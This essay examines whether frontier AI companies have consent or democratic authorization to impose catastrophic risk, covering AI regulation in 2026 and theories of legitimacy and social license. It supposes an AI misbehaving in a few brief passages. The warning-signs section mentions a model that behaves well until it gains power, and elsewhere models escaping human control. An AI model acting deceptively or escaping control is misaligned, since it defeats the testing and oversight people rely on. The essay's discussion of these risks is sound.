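But consent is also a permission, which people can withhold without a good reason. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if her reason is silly. Free, prior and informed consent gives a community similar protection for its land. On this view, a company that wants to impose a risk must obtain valid consent from the people exposed to it, who don't have to justify refusing.

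A patient who refuses surgery mostly affects herself, but a public that refuses frontier AI also affects people whom AI might have cured. Doing nothing is also not always safe. A town that blocks a water-treatment plant because of a false rumor may go on drinking dirty water, and its ignorance is then a real objection to its refusal.

Ignorance therefore counts against both accepting and refusing a risk, but more heavily against accepting one if the harm would be irreversible. It also gives people a better reason to say "not yet" than "never". Someone who withholds consent until independent inspectors have seen the test results is asking for something a company can provide, but someone who waits for the exact odds of extinction may never get them.

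## What formal authorization do frontier AI developers have?

Frontier AI developers have almost no formal authorization, because governments rarely require any. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, companies do not need approval from any public body to train or release a frontier model. China requires approval for chatbots open to the public, mostly to control political content. In June 2026 the US government used export controls, rather than an AI law, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

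### Permission, duties or silence

The law can forbid a risky activity until an authority approves it, allow it subject to duties, or contain nothing about it.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to license a nuclear reactor before a company can build and run it. The company submits safety and environmental studies, NRC staff and a separate committee of experts review them, and people the plant would affect can ask for a hearing. For two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, this process took from March 2008 to February 2012. The NRC can also withdraw permission to operate. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and it kept the plant closed for two years.

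An American company can sell a new toy without the government's permission, but it must have a laboratory test the toy for lead and must report dangerous defects. Officials can seek a recall or a fine once the toy is on sale.

When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, no law dealt specifically with airplanes. A farmer could still have sued a pilot who crashed into his barn, but Congress did not require pilots to have licenses until 1926.

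The practical difference is that if officials do nothing, the reactor stays off, while the toy goes on sale and the airplane takes off.

### Who has to say yes to a frontier model?

| Place | Approval needed to train? | Approval needed to release? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal law) | No | No | None specific to frontier models |
| California (SB 53) | No | No | Publish safety plans and reports, report serious incidents |
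| New York (RAISE Act) | No | No | Similar to California's, from January 2027 |
| European Union (AI Act) | No | No | Notify regulators, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| Britain | No | No | None specific to frontier models |
| China | No | Yes, for services open to the public | Security assessment and registration |

Companies need local permits for their data centers, and child-safety laws restrict some chatbots, but neither requires anyone to decide whether a model is too dangerous to build.

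California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But no state official judges whether a model is safe enough, so a company that followed its own plan and honestly reported a large risk could still release the model.

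SB 53 may also miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law because of changes she negotiated. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

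The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and order them to restrict or recall a model. A model stays on the market unless the Commission orders otherwise.

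Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only if their developers agree. It helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before the model's release in June 2026, but had no power to stop it.

China comes closest to requiring approval by law. Under rules from 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before offering it to the Chinese public. Under technical guidance, companies should test their models on at least 2,000 questions, largely about banned political content, discrimination and privacy. The rules do not cover training, or models that a company uses only internally. A regulator could therefore approve a chatbot without considering whether the model behind it could cause a catastrophe.

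### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also invited developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) stated that nothing in that part of the order authorized mandatory licensing or preclearance.

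American drug companies must also wait 30 days after filing their plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they first test a new drug on people, and the FDA can use that time to stop the trial. The June order gave officials no such power over AI models. Liu (2026) points out in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that companies face no legally enforceable punishment for ignoring the order's review process.

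Ten days later the government showed that it could stop a release by other means. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on June 12 the company received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) also reported the directive and the shutdown.

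*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also said the letter had given no specific details of the security concern.

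The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. The department wrote that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce warned it could reimpose the controls. Two frontier models had therefore been subject to a licensing requirement for 18 days, but it covered sharing them with foreigners, not releasing them to Americans.

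*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time that a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model. (Italy's privacy regulator had pushed ChatGPT offline for about a month in 2023, but only in Italy.)

In late June, the White House turned to OpenAI and asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) described this as the government's first request to restrict an American model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department cleared a wide release in July, after a preview for about 20 partners, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026).

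### Is this licensing in all but name?

The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president took control of releases in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar view by June 26. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised the voluntary order for rejecting mandatory licensing, but warned that the reviews could become a gatekeeping system that favored established companies.

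A request is not entirely voluntary when the government has just forced a rival's product offline. But the arrangement lacks much of what makes a nuclear license useful. The NRC publishes its standards. The White House completed its framework for testing models in August but had not released it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The tests in the June order also concern only cyberattacks, so a model could pass them and still escape human control or help someone make a biological virus.

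The classified tests may still be useful. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" while building the tests such an agency would need. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary presidential power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review. That power would be much closer to formal authorization, though a model would still go ahead unless the president objected.

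### What did the companies promise the White House?

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a document titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.)

The companies that signed the accord promised to set up strong internal controls, have independent auditors check that the controls work, and create board committees to consider the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of making the steps law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary (Scribner,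 Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

If an auditor finds that a company's controls on a new model do not work, the auditor reports this to a committee of the company's own board. The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop the release. The audits could still help, because directors who ignored a written warning might have to explain themselves in court after an accident.

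Voluntary commitments can also create legal risk for the companies that make them. After the Democrats won the midterms, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told the law firm's clients to expect more scrutiny from Congress and to think carefully before making such commitments. It also advised them to check that any commitments matched what they were telling regulators and state attorneys general.

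Voluntary standards sometimes become binding. Liu compares the June order with a federal cybersecurity framework that began as voluntary guidance in 2014. In 2017 the White House required federal agencies to use it, and it spread to private companies through government contracts. But President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which began as a voluntary code in 2012, never became law, and the 2015 draft bill had no sponsors in Congress. Liu thinks AI standards could follow the same path as the cybersecurity framework because the government buys so much AI. Officials would then have influence over their suppliers, but a company willing to lose federal contracts could still release what it liked.

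### Proposals for limits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go furthest. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes it, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

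Other proposals would give the government more information or narrower powers. The Center for American Progress describes two more bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address frontier risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

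An American licensing law might not survive in court. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting the open release of a model would be a prior restraint, a government block on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. But they think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so Congress may be able to impose some restrictions.

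On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. His objections seem serious, since a company could make a model much more dangerous without making it better at predicting text. But even with a better measure, someone would have to decide whether the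 safeguards are adequate, and if the companies decide, the limits are another voluntary accord.

International proposals are vaguer. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

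### Does silence mean permission?

One side of this dispute holds that people may do whatever the law does not forbid. In a free country, citizens do not need a permit for each new activity, and officials who could punish lawful conduct they disliked would have great power. Elected politicians have also had many chances to require approval for frontier models. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no such ban. On this view, voters who dislike the result should elect different politicians.

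The other side replies that inaction doesn't mean anyone has decided. A bill in Congress usually has to get through a committee, the House, a Senate where most bills need 60 of 100 votes, and the president. A bill with a 70% chance at each of these four stages would have a 0.7⁴, or about 24%, chance of becoming law, so it would probably fail even though it was likely to pass each stage. American courts are wary of reading much into such failures. The Supreme Court wrote in 1990 that "several equally tenable inferences" may be drawn from congressional inaction.

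An English case from 1979 supports both sides. James Malone, an antiques dealer, sued the police for tapping his telephone. Judge Robert Megarry ruled against him because no law forbade the tapping, but added that the subject clearly needed legislation. Parliament had not considered whether fighting crime justified the loss of privacy and decided to allow tapping. It passed a law only in 1985, after Malone had won at the European Court of Human Rights.

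The first side is right about what companies may lawfully do, and it would be unfair to punish them for doing what no rule forbade. It is also right that some governments have made a choice. California and the EU considered frontier AI and chose to impose duties on developers instead of requiring prior approval. But Congress has made no comparable choice, and Trump's order cannot make one for it. California and the EU also have not decided how large a chance of catastrophe a company may take.

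## Can public acceptance stand in for democratic authorization?

Public acceptance can sometimes replace a vote when a project's harms are local and people can stop them. It cannot for a catastrophic risk, because nobody keeps count of who has accepted the risk and people may get no chance to change their minds. A vote by one country's legislature would solve some of these problems, but it would not give a company the right to endanger the rest of the world.

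### The case for acceptance

Formal authorization is slower than public protest. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, but could not fine the makers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. Neighbors who object to a building site can turn up there the next morning. Elections also come only every few years and cover hundreds of issues at once, whereas people can withdraw their acceptance of one company over a single issue at any time.

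The law also fails to prevent a lot of harm, and community pressure can make up for some of that. Haines, Bice and colleagues (2022), in *Countering corporate power through social control*, point out that many of the harms businesses do are legal, and that enforcement is often lax when they are not. Breakey argues that community pressure can also help where regulators have grown too close to the companies they oversee.

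There is also no world legislature. If only a body that represents everyone exposed to a global risk can give permission to take it, no company could get permission, however safe and useful its work was. World opinion does exist, and pollsters can measure some of it.

Some writers go further and treat a social license as a social contract, an agreement that justifies power to the people who live under it. Lacey and Lamont, as summarized in *Social Licence to Operate* (Murrey, Jackson and Volonterio, 2023), used the philosopher John Rawls's work to analyze dealings over coal seam gas in Australia. On their account, the company and the residents take each other's reasons seriously, share some basic moral principles, and reach a decision through fair procedures.

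A social contract can be real or hypothetical. Immanuel Kant argued in 1793 that the social contract was never an actual event, and that lawmakers should use it to test whether a law is unjust, which it is if a whole people could not possibly have agreed to it. A mine could pass this test even if everyone living beside it objected, so the test cannot show that they have accepted the mine. A real contract requires an actual agreement. A gas company can negotiate one with the landowners whose fields it wants to drill, but no AI company has made an agreement with the 8.3 billion people it might endanger.

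### Does approval create a right?

*Legitimacy as Affirmation* makes a more direct argument that people's attitudes can license power.

According to *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, a citizen affirms her state when she supports its basic institutions because she is convinced they are just. Ruling is what states do, so in supporting the state she also affirms its rule over her and cannot consistently deny its right to enforce its laws. She can withdraw her affirmation at any time, which ends the state's authority over her.

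Applied to frontier AI, this argument would suggest that a man who understands the risk, and thinks companies are right to take it, has little ground for complaint if they put his life in danger. But *Legitimacy as Affirmation* denies that supporting a brand or a charity gives it any rights over its supporters. It also relies on political scientist David Easton's distinction between specific support, which is satisfaction with what the authorities deliver, and diffuse support, which is loyalty to the underlying system. Only diffuse support can give authority to a state. Someone who likes ChatGPT because it fixes her spreadsheets gives OpenAI something much closer to specific support.

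The argument also covers only the person who affirms. An Englishman may approve of the French state's power over French citizens, but his approval doesn't change what France may do to them. Similarly, an AI enthusiast can accept a risk only for himself.

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, distinguishes an institution's justification from its legitimacy. An institution is justified if it is a good thing to have, and legitimate if it has a right to rule particular people, which depends on its history with them. A security firm might patrol a street so well that burglaries stop, then bill every household. Most residents may be glad the firm exists, but it has no right to payment from households that never hired it. By the same reasoning, even proof that frontier AI will do more good than harm would not show that a company has the right to expose everyone to its risks.

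Simmons also objects to basing legitimacy on people's attitudes, because a state could then create its own right to rule by indoctrinating its subjects, or gain that right because they were badly mistaken about it. *Legitimacy as Affirmation* replies that affirmation won by trickery or manipulation doesn't count, any more than consent would. This is a fair reply, but it makes acceptance much less convenient to rely on, because a company citing a favorable poll would also have to show that the people polled were free to refuse and knew what they were accepting.

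Drivers impose small risks on pedestrians without asking each one's permission, but they don't decide for themselves how much danger pedestrians should put up with. Legislatures set speed limits, require insurance and can take away a license. A defender of AI companies might say that democratic authorization is a standard meant for governments, since OpenAI doesn't tax or imprison anyone and private citizens impose small risks on strangers all the time. But the comparison with driving suggests that AI companies need some form of public authorization, even if they don't need each person's consent.

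### Why an equal vote matters

Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, asks why some people should have the power to make rules for the rest if people are fundamentally equal. He thinks democracy gives the best available answer, because citizens have an equal say over who holds power and over the most basic laws. Good laws alone would not answer the question, since a kind dictator could write them.

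Buchanan was writing about governments, but the challenge applies well to a handful of executives who decide how much catastrophic risk everyone else should bear. Even if the executives judged the risk correctly, they would still have to explain why they were entitled to make that decision.

Buchanan requires democratic authorization only where the institutions for it exist. This may excuse companies from seeking a worldwide vote, since no institution can hold one, but it doesn't excuse an American company from needing authorization at home, because the United States has a Congress. Where democracy is impossible, Buchanan doesn't accept popularity as a substitute. He asks whether those in power do a credible job of protecting people's rights, use just means, and came to power without serious injustice, and a very popular company could fail all three tests.

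Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, adds that people should be able to see that their society treats them as equals. They will always disagree about what justice requires, so they can't all get the laws they want, but each can see that her vote counted as much as anyone else's. A woman who loses a referendum by 60% to 40% knows how the decision was made and that she had an equal say in it. If a company announces that it has a social license, she can't tell whether anyone counted her view.

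Christiano argues that a democratic decision loses its authority if it clearly violates basic democratic or liberal rights. It also loses authority if a sizable group almost never gets its way, because the group's members then have no real means of affecting the law. His remedies for such a group include partial self-government and strong rights to be consulted. A social license includes no equivalent protections, so herders who are outnumbered by townspeople have to rely on being able to disrupt a project, for example by blocking a road.

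### Can a company supply the missing procedure?

Companies could try to make up for the lack of a vote by adopting fair procedures of their own. Meta has gone a long way in this direction. Its Oversight Board works rather like a court, reviewing decisions about what users may post on Facebook and Instagram and publishing its reasons.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, grants that such a board can make decisions less arbitrary. However, he argues that it helps to justify how Meta moderates speech but doesn't explain why Meta should have so much power over speech. He writes that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". By public authorship he means that people can recognize the rules as their own, because institutions that represent them made the rules and can change them.

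An AI company could face the same objection even if it published clear safety rules, followed them consistently, explained each decision and let outsiders appeal. These measures would be useful, but the company would still have chosen the rules, the judges and the acceptable level of risk.

Abiri's evidence also shows how easily people can accept power they have no share in. He cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that Chinese respondents saw a policy as more legitimate when it was presented as lawful, even when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Neither gave the respondents any control over the censors. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to describe what people believe, and he thinks that citizens of democracies expect more than legal forms. He may be right, but the case for giving them a say would be just as strong if they stopped expecting more.

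He proposes "public constitutional AI", in which a public body would adopt the rules that guide a model, publish its reasons and amend the rules through public procedures. Countries could add their own rules to a shared base, since few people would recognize a single global rulebook as theirs. This could work well for deciding how a chatbot discusses religion or elections. It works less well for catastrophic risk, because a country's own rules can't keep an engineered virus from crossing its borders.

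### What a social license lacks

| | Authorization by a democratic legislature | Social license |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | A named body | Whoever the company or its critics count as the community |
| Terms | Written in a law or permit | Expectations, mostly unwritten, that differ between people |
| Votes | Citizens have equal votes for the people who decide | People who can disrupt the project count for more |
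| Minorities | Courts can often enforce their rights | They depend on the goodwill of others or their own power to disrupt |
| How to revoke it | Repeal the law or cancel the permit | No set procedure |

The last row reflects the fact that nothing obliges a company to stop when people change their minds about a project, even though they can supposedly withdraw a social license at any time. In practice, they have to make the project too expensive or embarrassing to continue. Villagers can sometimes do this to a mine, but it is much harder to do to an AI company.

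Because a social license has no named grantor, companies can also choose whom to listen to. Haines and colleagues describe research in which companies treated some residents as "mature" enough to represent their community and dismissed critics as "unsuitable". Residents could object that the company had chosen its own supporters, but they had no list of voters to show who was entitled to a say.

Real legislatures fall well short of the middle column. Donors get more attention than other citizens, and many voters live in districts where the result is never in doubt. But people can at least identify these failings and sue, campaign or vote to correct them. It is much harder to show that a company has wrongly claimed a social license when nobody has agreed how to measure one.

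### Whom does the idea serve?

Some critics think these gaps are the reason companies like the idea. John Owen and Deanna Kemp argued in 2013 that mining companies' concern with social license made people's perceptions more important than what the companies did for them. On this view, a company that hears complaints about dust can protect its license either by reducing the dust or by paying for a campaign that makes people mind it less.

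Murrey and colleagues make a broader criticism, based on a review of nine influential works on social license and their authors' links with industry. Moffat and Zhang's survey, for example, used money, documents and a list of contacts from a coal seam gas company. Murrey and colleagues argue that such research carries colonial assumptions because it takes for granted that communities want the kind of development a mine brings and will agree once they get a fair share, which leaves out the question of whether to mine at all.

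Critics also object that social license lets a company infer acceptance from a lack of opposition instead of asking the community to give or refuse consent. Disagreement is normally a reason to hold a vote, even in a divided country, yet companies sometimes say that communities are too divided for formal consent.

Part of this criticism goes too far. Murrey and colleagues repeat the claim that the mining industry coined the phrase in 1997, but people had already used it about colleges and banks. They also say that opposition leads only to adjustments and never threatens mining as such. That may be true of the industry worldwide, but opposition stopped the proposed mines in Esquel and Tambogrande. Nor does the idea always help business, and some executives clearly see it as a threat. Haines and colleagues report that Australian business leaders had the term removed from the stock exchange's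 proposed governance guidelines, and that one of them called it "politically correct nonsense".

Breakey gives a more balanced defense. He accepts that companies use the idea of a social license for publicity and that activists use it to attack lawful businesses. But he argues that it can also give directors a reason to discuss ethical problems they would otherwise ignore, and that it gives communities a way to appeal to the government when a company won't listen. IHRB's *Business and Society* defends a stricter version, in which a company can never award itself a social license and needs the consent of the people affected.

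The stricter version avoids much of the criticism but makes a social license far harder to get. No frontier AI company has one if everyone affected has to consent, while almost any company could claim one if silence is enough. An AI company that uses the phrase should therefore say which version it means.

### When withdrawal comes too late

Much of the appeal of a social license is that people can withdraw it. Suppose villagers accept a quarry, then find that its dust is making their children cough. They block the gate, the dust stops, and the company pays for the children's treatment. The villagers took a risk in accepting the quarry, but they were able to correct their mistake.

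This reasoning fails for some kinds of harm:

1. Accepting a project without a formal decision is reasonable partly because people can withdraw their acceptance if it goes badly.
2. Withdrawal protects people only if they can still stop the harm or get it repaired.
3. Some AI catastrophes could happen too quickly for anyone to stop them, and nobody could repair them.
4. For those catastrophes, the ability to withdraw acceptance protects nobody.
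5. Permission for a risk of that kind therefore has to come before anyone takes the risk.

The argument also applies to some mines. In January 2019, a dam holding mine waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed about 270 people, many of them in the mine's canteen. People living below the dam had no time to withdraw their acceptance of the mine. Governments should therefore inspect and approve such dams in advance instead of waiting for neighbors to complain.

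One objection is that the argument would forbid almost everything, since every fatal car crash is irreversible for the person who dies. But a society survives its car crashes and can learn from them, as it did by introducing seat belts, drunk-driving laws and safer junctions. After human extinction or a permanent loss of control, nobody could change the rules. The argument also permits irreversible risks, provided that somebody entitled to accept them has done so first.

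It is more reasonable to doubt that an AI catastrophe would be sudden. Humans might instead lose control over decades, as companies and governments handed more decisions to AI. People would then have plenty of time to object, but they might still withdraw their acceptance too late to act on it, because hospitals, banks and armies could no longer work without the systems the public wanted to switch off.

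### Do warning signs solve the problem?

Companies can reply that they don't release a dangerous model to everyone at once. They test it, give it to a few partners, watch what happens and then expand access. If the tests or the early users reveal a problem, the company can stop the rollout. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that a company can withdraw a frontier model from all its users very quickly.

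How much warnings reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on how often they come in time and how often people act on them. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without any warnings, *w* the chance that a clear warning would come before a catastrophe, and *s* the chance that someone would then prevent it. The remaining risk is *p* × (1 − *w* × *s*).

| Chance of a clear warning | Chance that someone acts in time | Risk that remains if *p* is 10% |
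|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 10% |
| 60% | 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.9% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why both parts matter. A 60% chance of a warning removes less than a third of the risk if people ignore half the warnings. Even in the last row, the remaining 1.9% chance of extinction would mean about 158 million expected deaths.

Acting on a warning may be harder than noticing it. The first sign of trouble will probably be ambiguous, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to read it as a false alarm. Its rivals may carry on even if it stops. The public may not hear about the warning, and then the company would decide whether to stop without the people whose acceptance is supposed to matter.

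Staged release works better for some dangers than others. It can reveal that customers are using a model to write computer viruses. It is less likely to expose a model that behaves well until it has more power, and it does nothing about harm that occurs during training or internal use. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

The reply therefore weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Good warnings make a risk smaller and easier to accept, but somebody still has to accept the remaining risk. Staged release would be a sensible condition of permission. For example, a legislature could require a company to stop after certain test results and let an independent inspector decide whether they had occurred, but that would be formal authorization with the warnings included in its terms.

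### Is acceptance necessary, or only evidence?

Public acceptance could still matter even if it isn't enough. One possibility is to require a company to have both a formal decision and the public's acceptance. This would protect people from a legislature under the industry's influence, but it would also give a second veto to whoever protested most loudly, including people who had lost a fair vote or been frightened by a false rumor.

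Acceptance could also serve as evidence for the people who decide. Residents may know about harms that officials have missed, and a rule that most people hate is unlikely to last. Breakey describes a similar proposal by Ghori and Yasin, who want to use social license to regulate autonomous weapons. Under their proposal, lawmakers would judge what the public accepts and legislate accordingly. In countries where lawmakers don't do this, campaign groups would first spell out which weapons people reject, which would put pressure on governments to act.

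In 2014 thousands of people camped near Bentley, New South Wales, to stop Metgasco from drilling for gas. The state government suspended the company's approval, saying that Metgasco had not consulted people properly. A court ruled the suspension unlawful the following year, and the government then bought back the company's licenses for A$25 million. The protest gave officials a reason to reconsider, but they still had to follow the law and pay for ending rights that the state had granted.

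Treating acceptance as evidence seems better in most cases, because it lets officials ask why people object and how many of them do. But it also lets officials ignore the answers. If a decision is so important that public acceptance should be a condition, the government can hold a vote. Austria did this in November 1978, after building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf but before switching it on. Voters rejected the plant by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes, and it never opened. The vote could settle such a close dispute, which no survey of the plant's social license could have done, because people on both sides knew the question, the rules and the result.

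### Could one legislature authorize a risk to the world?

If Congress passed a law allowing companies to build superintelligence under strict conditions, the companies would have much better authorization than they have now. Americans would know who had made the decision and on what terms, and they could vote for people who promised to repeal the law. But Congress has no authority to accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries, who make up 96% of those exposed to it.

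Christiano thinks that Canadians, Mexicans and Europeans ought to have some say in what happens in the United States, even though they can't vote there. For now, he would give them that say through negotiation between governments, provided the governments represent their people and the stronger countries don't take unfair advantage of the weaker ones. If the United States offered a poor country cheap access to medical AI in return for its agreement, the deal might fail the second condition, especially if the country expected the United States to go ahead anyway.

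Lefkowitz (2016) argues that Christiano's principle of equality can guide how countries make common rules but doesn't determine which countries have to accept common rules in the first place. Lefkowitz thinks Christiano needs some version of the all-affected principle to settle that. For a risk of extinction, the principle would cover every country.

Congress could forbid American companies to build superintelligence without asking anyone else, much as a man can decide not to light a fire in a shared building without consulting the other tenants, though they might object if the fire were their only source of heat. It would need the agreement of others only if it wanted to permit development, because that would expose them to the danger. Even a legislature that imposed a ban would have reason to negotiate, since the ban would not stop companies in other countries.

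Governments have agreed to limit a shared danger without creating a world legislature. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and more than 100 countries eventually joined it. France and China refused to sign and went on testing above ground, China until 1980. The treaty still ended atmospheric testing by the United States and the Soviet Union, which had done most of it.
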